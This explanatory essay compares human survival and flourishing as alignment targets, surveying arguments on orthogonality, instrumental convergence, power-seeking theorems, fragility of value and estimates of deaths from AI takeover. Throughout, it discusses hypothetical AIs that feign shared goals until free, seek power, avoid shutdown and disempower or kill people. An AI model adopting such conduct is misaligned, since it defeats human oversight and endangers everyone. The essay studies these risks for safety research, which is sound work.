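# Human survival and human flourishing as targets for AI alignment: how their sizes compare

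## Keeping people alive and making the future good

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of it concerns future systems more capable than any human, because people might be unable to correct such a system's goals once it is running. Researchers often express the fear that advanced AI will kill everyone, and also the fear that the future will hold very little of what people care about, whether or not people survive. An AI with slightly wrong goals might leave people alive but still waste nearly everything else. Researchers disagree sharply over how much easier it is to prevent the first disaster than the second, and the answer affects how accurate an AI's goals have to be.

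### What it means for an AI to have a goal

People say a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, without supposing that it wants anything. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) describes a spectrum that runs from the thermostat to a utility maximizer, an agent with a rule that scores every outcome (a utility function), which always takes the action it expects to score highest. A cleverer thermostat that also works the windows is further along the spectrum, and a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to hold one room at 68 degrees is much further along. No physical system reaches the far end, because the computation is intractable, and Grace suspects that humans may not be very far along either.

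A system at the maximizing end of the spectrum can use any resource that would raise its score even slightly, so a great many goals put it in competition with people. Grace contrasts this with an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. Such an AI plans and forecasts, but it does not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it did not learn to behave that way.

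There is evidence that today's language models can have internal goals in a stronger sense than a thermostat does. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, define a goal as an internal state with three properties: the system commits to it before acting, can carry it out by different means, and sustains it until the job is done. They looked for such states in a coding model that was working through a list of small tasks. From the model's internal activity, they could identify the next task more than 90% of the time, three tokens (word fragments) before the code for it began. When they copied that activity into the model's processing of a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task in that language's code. But these goals came from the prompt and lasted only a few lines, so they are far from a lasting preference about the state of the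 world.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that researchers have no established method for attributing preferences of that larger kind. They give two reasons to distrust the obvious approach, which is to watch behavior. An agent that lacks skill may fail and so appear to lack the goal, and an agent with bad goals may behave well for as long as good behavior serves it. In their experiment, a language model had to steer through small mazes to a marked square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. When two routes were equally short and one passed the key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the square slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71% against 76%).

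### Why the goal may be a proxy

Pursuing the useless key is a harmless example of a mismatch that could be serious in a more powerful system. Humans' *true values* are the standard by which they would judge an outcome, and a *proxy goal* is a goal that only partly matches that standard. Nobody can write the true values down, so developers train a system on examples and ratings, and the system ends up with whatever goal the training produces.

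Grace describes two ways that goal could go wrong. First, training uses a finite number of examples, so the learned goal will not match the intended one exactly, though Grace thinks the error may be very small. Second, training may produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share the intended goal until it is free to act on its own. Such a system's real goal could be almost anything. A developer may also choose a proxy goal on purpose. An AI told to maximize company revenue could serve the company well for some time, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone else.

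Some philosophers expect such errors to shrink. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations, their goals can go wrong in fewer ways, much as happens with humans. The known failures come largely from very simple systems, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is a fair point about understanding, but it leaves open whether a system that understands what people value will also pursue it.

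### Why intelligence does not supply good goals

The *orthogonality thesis* addresses that question. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) says roughly that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could, for example, have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

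The thesis survives some common objections. Even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be an excellent planner. Bostrom allows a few minor exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

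Bostrom notes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. It also does not imply that all goals are equally likely to come out of training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the modest practical point that a very capable system is not guaranteed to care about human welfare. This removes one reason to expect that humans will survive and that the future will be good, but it gives no probability for either outcome.

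*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation of intelligence from values. It calls the scenario of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is never free of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept much of this, since he too expects an evolved alien to care about food, injury and offspring. But his claim is about what is possible for a mind that did not evolve. Even if the objection holds for AI, a system whose values grow out of its own needs may not look after anyone else's.

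A powerful AI would be dangerous even if it were merely indifferent to people. Bostrom's companion thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals from being altered and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. *AGI ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this thesis to people, arguing that they are made of atoms an AI could use for something else, so an AI that cares nothing for them gives up usable material by leaving them alive.

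### Survival, flourishing and five outcomes

*Survival* means that some living humans, or people continuous with them, still exist after advanced AI holds most power, however well or badly they live. *Flourishing* means that the future realizes most of what humans would value if they had thought longer and knew more. The *target* for each is the set of outcomes that count as success, or the set of AI goals that lead to them. Several kinds of survival without flourishing fall between the worst outcome and the best.

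| Outcome | What happens | Survival | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain, and nobody continuous with them | No | No, with rare exceptions |
| Survivors in a shelter | A remnant lives in an enclosed habitat, or as digitized minds, while industry ruins the Earth | Yes | No |
| Earth kept but control lost | The Earth stays habitable and daily life goes on, but AIs decide everything larger | Yes | No |
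| Comfortable lives arranged by others | AIs provide people with long and pleasant lives, on terms that the AIs set | Yes | Mostly no, but disputed |
| A future shaped by human values | What people would value on reflection steers what happens | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, discusses the second and third outcomes. Greenblatt uses *AI takeover* to mean that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He argues that an AI with a very weak preference for keeping people alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving the Earth would take more resources, though still a tiny share of what the AI could eventually reach. Survivors would live in a state of *disempowerment*,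 no longer deciding what happens to them or to the future.

Survival is a weak target because humanity can survive even if many people die. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would cause literal extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of all living people in expectation. These numbers imply that, on average, roughly a third of people die in the takeovers that humanity survives. It is also unclear what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts digitizing a person as death unless that person would be fine with it on reflection. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, says in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that builds an optimized facsimile of humanity has not spared anyone.

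Whether comfortable lives arranged by others fall short of flourishing depends on what people turn out to value. Yudkowsky and Soares think the shortfall would be enormous. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call it a waste of a universe to confine humanity to a terrarium when it could have filled the stars. One commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones get killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares replied that many people say this, but he guessed they would change their minds on reflection. If the commenter is right, a good terrarium comes close to flourishing, and the gap between the two targets is much smaller.

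Flourishing futures are not strictly a subset of those in which people survive, so survival is not by definition the larger target. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced humans as the final form of intelligent life, and Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's side. Someone with such views could count a rich civilization of non-human minds as a success even if no humans survived. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that they too would value strange new minds, even ones with nothing human about them. But they regard wiping out humanity as a tragedy in its own right, and they expect an AI built in haste to leave the galaxies empty of anyone who could enjoy them. A flourishing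 future could also lack humans without anyone being killed, if people made a free and well-informed choice to change themselves into something no longer human.

### The claim in three parts

People who say that survival is the easier thing to secure may mean any of three things:

1. The survival target is larger. More of the possible outcomes, or of the possible AI goals, keep people alive than make the future good.
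2. The survival target is easier to hit. Developers using real methods are more likely to produce an AI that keeps people alive.
3. The survival target tolerates more *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly an agent selects outcomes for a high score on its goal. Picking the best of 1,024 options applies 10 bits of pressure, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 down to one.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A larger target is not always easier to hit, because training does not pick goals at random. Almost no arrangement of pixels looks like a human face, yet image generators produce convincing faces nearly every time. Grace uses this comparison for how well a machine might learn values. Survival could therefore be a much larger target than a good future, even if developers who aim at good values generally achieve both or neither. Survival could also be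 easier to hit without being larger, because developers can state and check "these people are alive", whereas nobody can state what humanity would value on reflection.

Targets also differ in how well they hold up when an AI optimizes hard. An AI that maximizes the number of humans its sensors register as alive might protect people well while it has few options, then find, with better technology, that easily made imitations of people score higher. Its developers would have hit an easy target that fails under strong optimization. An AI with a completely reliable refusal to kill might be very hard to build, but it would not become more lethal however hard it pursued its other aims.

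Yudkowsky and Soares hold that survival is nearly as hard to secure as flourishing. Soares writes that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), the best-known argument that a small error in values ruins the future, is about flourishing. In *AGI ruin* he asks for much less ("if there are any survivors, you solved alignment") and still thinks current methods will fail.

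The researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks survival is much easier to achieve. He argues that sparing people would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a slight preference for sparing them could be enough for it to do so. He puts the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than to 99%. Greenblatt reasons similarly. Neither thinks a takeover would be acceptable, and Greenblatt expects it to make the future much less good even if everyone lives.

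Grace and the AI researcher Alex Turner doubt that flourishing is as fragile as Yudkowsky claims. Grace argues that human values differ from person to person, so they cover a range, and an AI whose values were slightly off center might still fall within it. In her earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she suggests that people might recognize the result as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one possible. Turner argues that a mind's values guide which plans it looks for, so the mind need not treat an imperfect value as a score to exploit. If Grace and Turner are right, the two targets may lie close together because flourishing is easier to achieve than people feared, and Soares's pessimism about survival would also lose much of its support.

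## What it means for one target to be larger than another

Anyone who claims that survival is a larger target than flourishing has to say how they are measuring. There are at least four ways to do it:

- *Share of outcomes*: of all the ways the future could go, the fraction that count as success.
- *Share of goals*: of all the goals an AI could have, the fraction whose pursuit would lead to success.
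- *Description length*: the number of bits it takes to specify the target.
- *Error tolerance*: how far training can miss the intended goal before the result stops counting as success.

These measures can give different results. Suppose that an AI wants to collect stamps, and that the cheapest way to get them is to pay people to make them. A large share of stamp-collecting goals would then lead the AI to keep people alive, even though only a tiny share of possible arrangements of matter contain living people. Error tolerance also depends on where developers aim, because a small mistake can miss even a large target if they aim near its edge.

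### Counting in bits

Each time a target's share of outcomes halves, reaching it from a random start takes one more bit of optimization pressure. Flourishing therefore takes more bits than survival by this amount:

extra bits = log₂(share of survival outcomes ÷ share of flourishing outcomes)

Nobody knows either share, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one outcome in a thousand keeps people alive and one in a billion makes the future good. Survival then takes about 10 bits and flourishing about 30. The survival target is a million times larger, so flourishing takes about 20 more bits.

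Suppose instead that survival takes 1,000 bits of selection and flourishing takes 1,020. The survival target is still about a million times larger, but securing survival takes 98% of the selection that a good future requires. Soares's view that sparing people is almost as hard as solving alignment fits this second pair of numbers, while Christiano's view fits the first pair better, even though the two could agree about the ratio of the targets' sizes.

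The shares depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If each of the five broad outcomes, from extinction to a future shaped by human values, counts as one case, people survive in four out of five. The share in which they survive falls very close to zero if every arrangement of atoms is counted separately. The same choice affects any estimate of how rare good futures are.

Description length is also measured in bits, but it is a different quantity from a target's share of possible outcomes. If all the air in a room gathered in the left half, that state's share of possible arrangements would correspond to about one bit per molecule, or roughly 10²⁷ bits, yet one short sentence describes it. "Some people are still alive" and "the future contains most of what people would value on reflection" are also short, but they are sufficient descriptions only for a reader who already knows a great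 deal about people. An AI that has learned about people from human writing might need few extra bits to identify either target, while a system that starts with nothing but physics would need a very long description of each. Some researchers have tried to prove how much information a safe objective must contain, which concerns description length rather than share.

### Why few arrangements of matter keep people alive

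People die within minutes without oxygen, within days without water and within weeks without food. They also need temperatures within a narrow range and air free of poisons. Nearly all of the universe is a cold vacuum, and most of the Earth's volume is hot rock. An AI that rearranged the planet without regard to these needs would be very unlikely to meet them.

The conditions also have to last. Suppose the last habitable place has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year. The chance of it lasting a thousand years would be about 37%, and the chance of it lasting ten thousand would be about 1 in 22,000. Indefinite survival requires something that keeps correcting problems as they arise.

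However, the world starts with people alive, so an AI that changed very little would leave them alive whatever its goals were. The fact that people survive in only a small share of outcomes therefore matters most for an AI that remakes its surroundings on a large scale. A good future, by contrast, probably requires a lot to change.

Remmelt Ellen, building on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argues that advanced machines would eventually do this even if nobody had given them a harmful goal. The theory, explained in a series of posts called *Substrate Needs Convergence*, applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI) extensive enough to form a machine ecosystem that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. According to the theory, evolutionary pressure would gradually push such a system to expand, and over the long term the Earth would become uninhabitable for biological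 life. This implies that the only safe course is not to build AGI.

Ellen sets out the reasoning in *The convergent dynamic we missed*:

1. Machine parts interact with their surroundings in more ways than any built-in control system can detect and correct.
2. Some of these uncontrolled effects help to maintain or copy the very hardware that produced them.
3. Over time, hardware whose side effects suit its own needs becomes more common. Machines need different conditions from people, so the environment drifts outside the range in which people can live.

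Ellen contrasts this pressure, which comes from outside through selection among parts, with instrumental convergence, which comes from an AI planning toward its goals. An AI could aim to protect people and still be part of a process that kills them. If Ellen is right, survival is a vanishingly small target in any long future with self-sufficient machines, and so is every good future that includes humans.

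Machines and people have different needs. Chip factories use furnaces that would kill anyone inside, and a finished chip needs no food or air. A commenter on *The Control Problem*, a longer presentation of the theory, took this difference to be the theory's key claim. The commenter found it plausible that machines would displace people in this way, but thought that calling it logically inevitable weakened the case. Ellen answered that the difference in needs is only one premise, and that the rest of the argument comes from the limits on control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* is a sympathetic summary whose writer became less skeptical after studying the theory but declined to say whether it is true.

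The claim about control is the weakest part of the theory. To keep people alive, a control system has to hold a fairly small number of quantities, such as temperature and oxygen, within bounds. It does not have to correct every effect, just as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without tracking individual molecules. Ellen needs to show that uncontrolled effects must eventually overwhelm every such system, including ones run by an AI far more capable than people. Observing that control is generally imperfect does not establish this. The theory does identify a risk to survival that would remain even if an AI had good goals, but its scope is limited. It would apply weakly or not at all to workers bioengineered from living tissue, because their needs would be close to ours.

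### Why few goals might spare people

An open-ended goal is one an AI can always advance further, such as computing more digits of pi. If instrumental convergence holds, an AI with such a goal has reason to acquire resources without limit and, Bostrom adds, to eliminate potential threats, which might include people. If most goals give an AI these reasons, the goals under which people would survive are a small share of all goals, even though hardly any of the others involve hostility to people.

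*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to formalize part of this argument. It studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. In the paper's simplest example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more options, or shut down permanently.

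One definition of a state's *power* is how well an agent could do from there, on average, across a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent is stuck with that state's reward. A state from which the agent can choose to settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

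Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for "most" reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. They define "most" by shuffling a reward function, which assigns the same rewards to different states. A choice is better for most reward functions if, whichever one you start with, at least as many shuffles favor it as favor the alternative. This definition allows a tie, but the majority is often very large. For example, an agent might care only about its long-run average reward and be able to settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown. If all the rewards differ, shutdown is the best choice in only one shuffle in 1,000. Similarly, most reward functions make it optimal for Pac-Man to avoid immediate death, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

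This result about avoiding shutdown falls far short of proving that most goals lead to human extinction. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so shuffling may be a poor guide to the rewards that real systems get. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

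### What philosophers say about the theorems

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, asks what would follow if an AI's desires were effectively random. Gallow gives every possible world an independent random score and works out which acts a rational agent would choose. The worlds are detailed enough to include the choice itself, so the agent can care about means as well as ends. For example, an AI that values computing pi might prefer not to interrupt that work to destroy humanity.

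Given any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, it is more likely to choose acts with more predictable results. The score of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average, so it tends to be middling, while an act that leads to one world can score very high or very low. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires and toward acts that allow more choices later. There is no general bias toward staying alive or gathering resources. Plans that gather power are favored because they allow more choices later but disfavored because they are less predictable, and Gallow does not know which effect would be larger.

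Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. But an agent with random desires would still be dangerous. Gallow proves that such an agent, facing *n* options, has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of picking each one. If one of three options would kill everyone, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing it. The share of goals that would let humans survive is much larger on Gallow's argument than on Bostrom's, but survival still isn't likely enough to rely on.

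Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds more truth in the idea that most goals favor power. It defines power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

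Real options are rarely this easy to rank. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between ruling out one, which leaves the other nine equally likely, and raising the chance of one to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%. If the agent hates one outcome and is happy with the rest, it should rule out the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second option, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. So we can't say which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts its choice, without knowing something about its goals.

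This problem shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because that ability would help with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the convergence argument predicts more about an AI that could realistically take over the world than about one surrounded by rivals of similar strength. Even then, one agent's power need not reduce another's. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

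David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money can be useful to you without your pursuing it, and you can pursue it without being willing to rob a bank. Very few people try to rule the world, and most would not enjoy it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad thinks the theorems do not come close to showing this. They show that an agent tends to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and this would also be true of an agent that wanted to help people or save whales.

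Thorstad illustrates the trouble with counting reward functions by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among activities there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. That may be true, in which case there is an easy way to make most agents harmless. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would regard counting sheep as much the same as being shut down. In that case, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do, so counting states cannot show that agents avoid shutdown either.

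Thorstad adds that reshuffling an agent's values may produce values the agent could not easily have had. A decent person who has the chance to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Because there are more ways to hurt her than to help, most reshufflings of the person's values favor a crime. This does not show that the person came close to being a criminal. Likewise, most of the goals in the count may be ones that an AI is unlikely to acquire if it learns values from reasonably good examples.

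In another reply, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support its conclusion about danger.

These replies weaken the inference from "most possible goals" to "the goals AIs will have", but they don't show that training will produce goals under which people survive. Shares of possible goals are useful mainly as a warning about what could happen if developers had no influence over an AI's goals. These shares bear more directly on survival than on flourishing, because a goal can be indifferent to power and still be nothing like what humans value, and an AI with excellent values might seek a great deal of power to make the future good.

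### From a faulty goal to extinction

Even an AI that has a bad goal and wants power has to do a lot more before nobody is left. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, borrow the idea of failure analysis from engineering, where one traces how a fault gets past each safeguard. They argue that a faulty goal by itself does not establish extinction. For a route that runs through a catastrophe, someone has to show that:

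1. the AI's behavior would have serious effects in the real world;
2. those effects would spread on a very large scale;
3. people's attempts to intervene would fail;
4. the result would be a catastrophe for civilization as a whole;
5. whatever might have preserved or restored humanity afterwards would also fail.

Evidence for one step is not necessarily evidence for the next. The last step is especially demanding for extinction, because people live all over the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Even if an AI wrecked the global economy and every government, something else would still have to kill the scattered survivors.

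A good future is easier to lose than survival. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a second route in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, gradually lose any real influence, and then lose every realistic means of getting it back. This could happen without a disaster, while people remain numerous and prosperous. Showing that people would be permanently disempowered therefore does not show that they would go extinct, though people often use one as evidence for the other.

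The list is a good test of whether an argument is complete, but its length does not make extinction improbable. The steps are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply five modest probabilities together. An AI capable enough to defeat all human resistance could probably also find the survivors if it aimed to kill them, and an AI that covered the planet with industry would kill them without looking for them. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that several steps may happen at once, and they do not estimate the overall risk. With less capable systems, people would have a separate chance to stop the process at each step.

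### How much error each target tolerates

Sienicki and Sienicki also prove a limit on how much can be lost when an AI's goal is slightly wrong. Suppose that people's true values give each of the AI's possible plans a score, and that the AI's proxy goal scores each plan within some amount ε of its true score. If the AI picks the plan with the highest proxy score, that plan's true score is at most 2ε below the best plan's. The gap is largest when the proxy overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best plan by ε.

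Another example with invented numbers shows how survival could tolerate more error than a good future. Suppose the best plan has a true score of 100, people survive under any plan that scores above 20, and the future is good under any plan that scores above 90. Survival would then be guaranteed if the errors were smaller than 40 points, but a good future would be guaranteed only if they were smaller than 5. By this measure, survival would tolerate eight times as much error.

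The guarantee depends on the error being small for every plan, including plans nobody has thought of, but developers can test only a sample during training. A proxy might be off by one point on every plan they test and by 90 on some strange plan that a more capable AI would discover. If that plan replaces people with imitations, this one error is enough to miss both targets, even though survival is the more forgiving target when errors are spread evenly.

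### Small targets that people hit anyway

Aircraft, like the convincing faces that image generators produce, show that a tiny target can be easy to hit. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Likewise, only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but natural selection produced flying animals more than once.

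Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the flourishing that is possible. They use aircraft to explain why such a future might still be fairly likely, and they also compare reaching one to sailing to a small, distant island. The expedition's chances of success depend on the size of the island, but also on how well the crew can navigate, whether they are trying to get there, and whether it is enough for a few smaller boats to arrive.

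The same applies to survival. Even if only a tiny share of outcomes or goals keeps people alive, developers who know how to aim for that share might hit it reliably. And a large target offers little protection if nobody knows how to aim for it, or if competition pushes developers to aim for something else.

Aircraft are an encouraging example partly because their designers could fail many times. Early machines crashed, and other people studied the wreckage and built better ones. Natural selection eliminated an enormous number of animals that flew badly or not at all. Developers can also test AI systems and learn from failures that do limited damage. But if an AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to correct the design. A future that fell short of flourishing might be easier to repair, if the people living in it still had enough power to change it.

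## The argument that a small error in values loses everything

The belief that a good future is a tiny target owes much to Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals. He writes that the claim relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts, and he mostly states the conclusion without repeating the case for it, so readers have to piece the argument together.

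### The premises

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human values have many dimensions, such as a desire for novelty, for real achievement and for conscious experience.
2. Some of these dimensions are individually necessary. If one is missing, the others are worth almost nothing.
3. Most possible minds do not have these values.
4. A powerful optimizer keeps the goal it has, so it will not add a missing value later.
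5. Therefore, if a powerful optimizer shapes the future and its goal lacks one necessary dimension, the future will have almost no worth.

Premise 2 is a claim about how values combine. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of six dimensions. If its worth is the average of the scores, a zero on one dimension lowers it by at most a sixth of the maximum. If its worth is their product, a single zero makes the future worthless. Yudkowsky thinks at least a few human values combine more like the product. He does not think they all do, and people would be glad to lose some of them. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of his post, gave the example of being most motivated when there is someone to fear and hate.

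Yudkowsky's main illustration of premise 3 is boredom. Any agent that learns about its surroundings has to divide its time between trying new options and using the best one it has found. An efficient agent with 1,000 dinners to eat and ten restaurants to choose from might try each restaurant five times and then eat at its favorite for the remaining 950 nights. Most people would want a change long before those nights were over, even if they knew which restaurant they liked best. Yudkowsky argues that this taste for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and that most possible utility maximizers would keep repeating the best option they had found.

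A superintelligence would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already had, so intelligence alone would not lead it to give up endless repetition as pointless. A paperclip maximizer that considered becoming fond of novelty would predict fewer paperclips and decide against it. Yudkowsky adds that the values that would condemn this outcome exist only in human brains, so if an AI wiped out those values, nothing would be left that wanted to restore them. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose lives he could not understand, but he considers the wish for a strange and wonderful future a human value too, and he expects such a future only if someone who wants it works to bring it about.

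### Three missing values, and who is left alive

Yudkowsky describes three minds that have almost all of human values but lack one part. He does not say what happens in each case to the people already alive.

A mind without boredom replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach. This could happen whether or not people survive. If an AI gave the experience to existing people, they would survive and live the same perfect hour over and over. If it built new minds that could have the experience using fewer resources, it would have no further use for people and might take them apart for materials.

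Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. An AI that applied the same goal to people might keep them in machines that supplied the feelings. They would survive, possibly in delight, but they would not be flourishing, at least for anyone who thinks that contact with reality matters. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* has a cruder example, in which a badly built AGI turns people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm". It is debatable whether the blobs would still be the same people.

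The last mind lacks only the value humans place on subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible. A universe with no experience in it would contain no waking humans. But such an AI might instead leave eight billion people alive on Earth and fill the rest of the galaxy with unconscious machinery, which would still lose nearly all the potential value.

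The argument is therefore about flourishing and doesn't settle whether anyone survives. Yudkowsky's image of a universe tiled with paperclips does imply that everyone is dead, but only on the further assumption that the AI will use all the matter it can reach, leaving none for people.

Turner uses a similar assumption to fill a gap in the argument, since a future that nothing steers toward human values isn't automatically worthless. Turner suggests that the simplest link is resources. A decent world takes resources, and most purposes are best served by using them for something else. The same reasoning applies to survival, because keeping a planet habitable also takes resources. But it applies less strongly, because keeping people alive takes vastly less than filling the universe with good lives.

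A small error in an AI's values can also lead to survival without flourishing, or to flourishing without the survival of existing people. An AI whose only human value was the wish to keep people alive might store everyone unconscious in tanks forever. An AI with every human value except attachment to the particular people who exist might replace them all with happier ones.

### What strong optimization adds

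In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument that value is fragile. The closest he has found is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, which is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. The argument has four steps:

1. Among familiar options, the proxy goal and the true values mostly agree.
2. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of options, and in most of that space they no longer agree.
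3. By the standard of the true values, the option with the highest proxy score is therefore no better on average than one picked at random.
4. Random arrangements of matter are almost all worthless.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that he has yet to see a rigorous version of the argument that a small error in values loses everything. He does not consider it airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

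Step 3 looks too strong. If an AI's goal gives enough weight to happy people, the options that score highest will contain happy people, so they will be very unlike a random arrangement of matter. Those futures could still be worthless for the reason given in premise 2, but that claim needs a separate argument. Step 2 also holds only if the proxy is badly wrong about some option. A commenter replying to Carlsmith pointed out that maximizing a proxy does little harm if the proxy is nearly right about every option. Theorems on misspecified goals describe some cases in which a proxy fails badly on unfamiliar options.

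Paperclips are a poor example of a small error. An AI that makes paperclips produces almost nothing that people value even if it optimizes weakly, so the example suggests that a wrong goal ruins the future at any strength of optimization. Carlsmith thinks a better comparison is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly flawed concepts of all three. It is much less clear how strongly that AI would have to optimize before it did something its developers would hate. People with similar values usually act similarly in ordinary life. For example, someone who wants to maximize total happiness and someone who wants to maximize average happiness would both cure a painful disease. But they could disagree if they had the power to choose how many people exist, because the first may want an enormous population of moderately happy people and the second a tiny population of ecstatic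 ones.

The paperclip maximizer also has features that an AI with slightly wrong values might lack. It always wants more resources, it cares about the distant future as much as the present, and it wants only one kind of thing. An AI that got 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources would have much less reason to seize the galaxies. Researchers working on soft optimization are trying to make capable AIs pursue their goals less intensely, and if they succeed, advanced AI need not lead to extreme optimization.

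Some slight differences in values also do no harm. "Make at least one paperclip" sounds close to "make as many paperclips as possible", but an AI with the modest goal could leave nearly everything for other uses. Carlsmith points out that fragility does not apply to people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Paperclips do not suffer, so by these people's standard a universe of paperclips would be close to a success, even though everyone had died.

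Many people feel that the problem would be less serious if several AIs shared power. Carlsmith has looked for a good reason to think so and not found a strong one. If one AI wants paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, they might divide up the universe and fill it with all three. Having more AIs raises the chance that one of them has your values, but on the fragility view it would need to have them exactly. Perhaps agents that keep interfering with each other produce something healthier than each would alone, though nobody has explained in detail why this would make the future better for someone with no share of the power.

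One commenter suggested an exception if AIs want others to run their own part of the world as they see fit. A group of such AIs could cooperate to protect everyone's independence. Slight differences in their other values would then matter much less, because people would keep their part of the world. The commenter didn't know whether the AIs would keep respecting others' independence as they reflected on their values.

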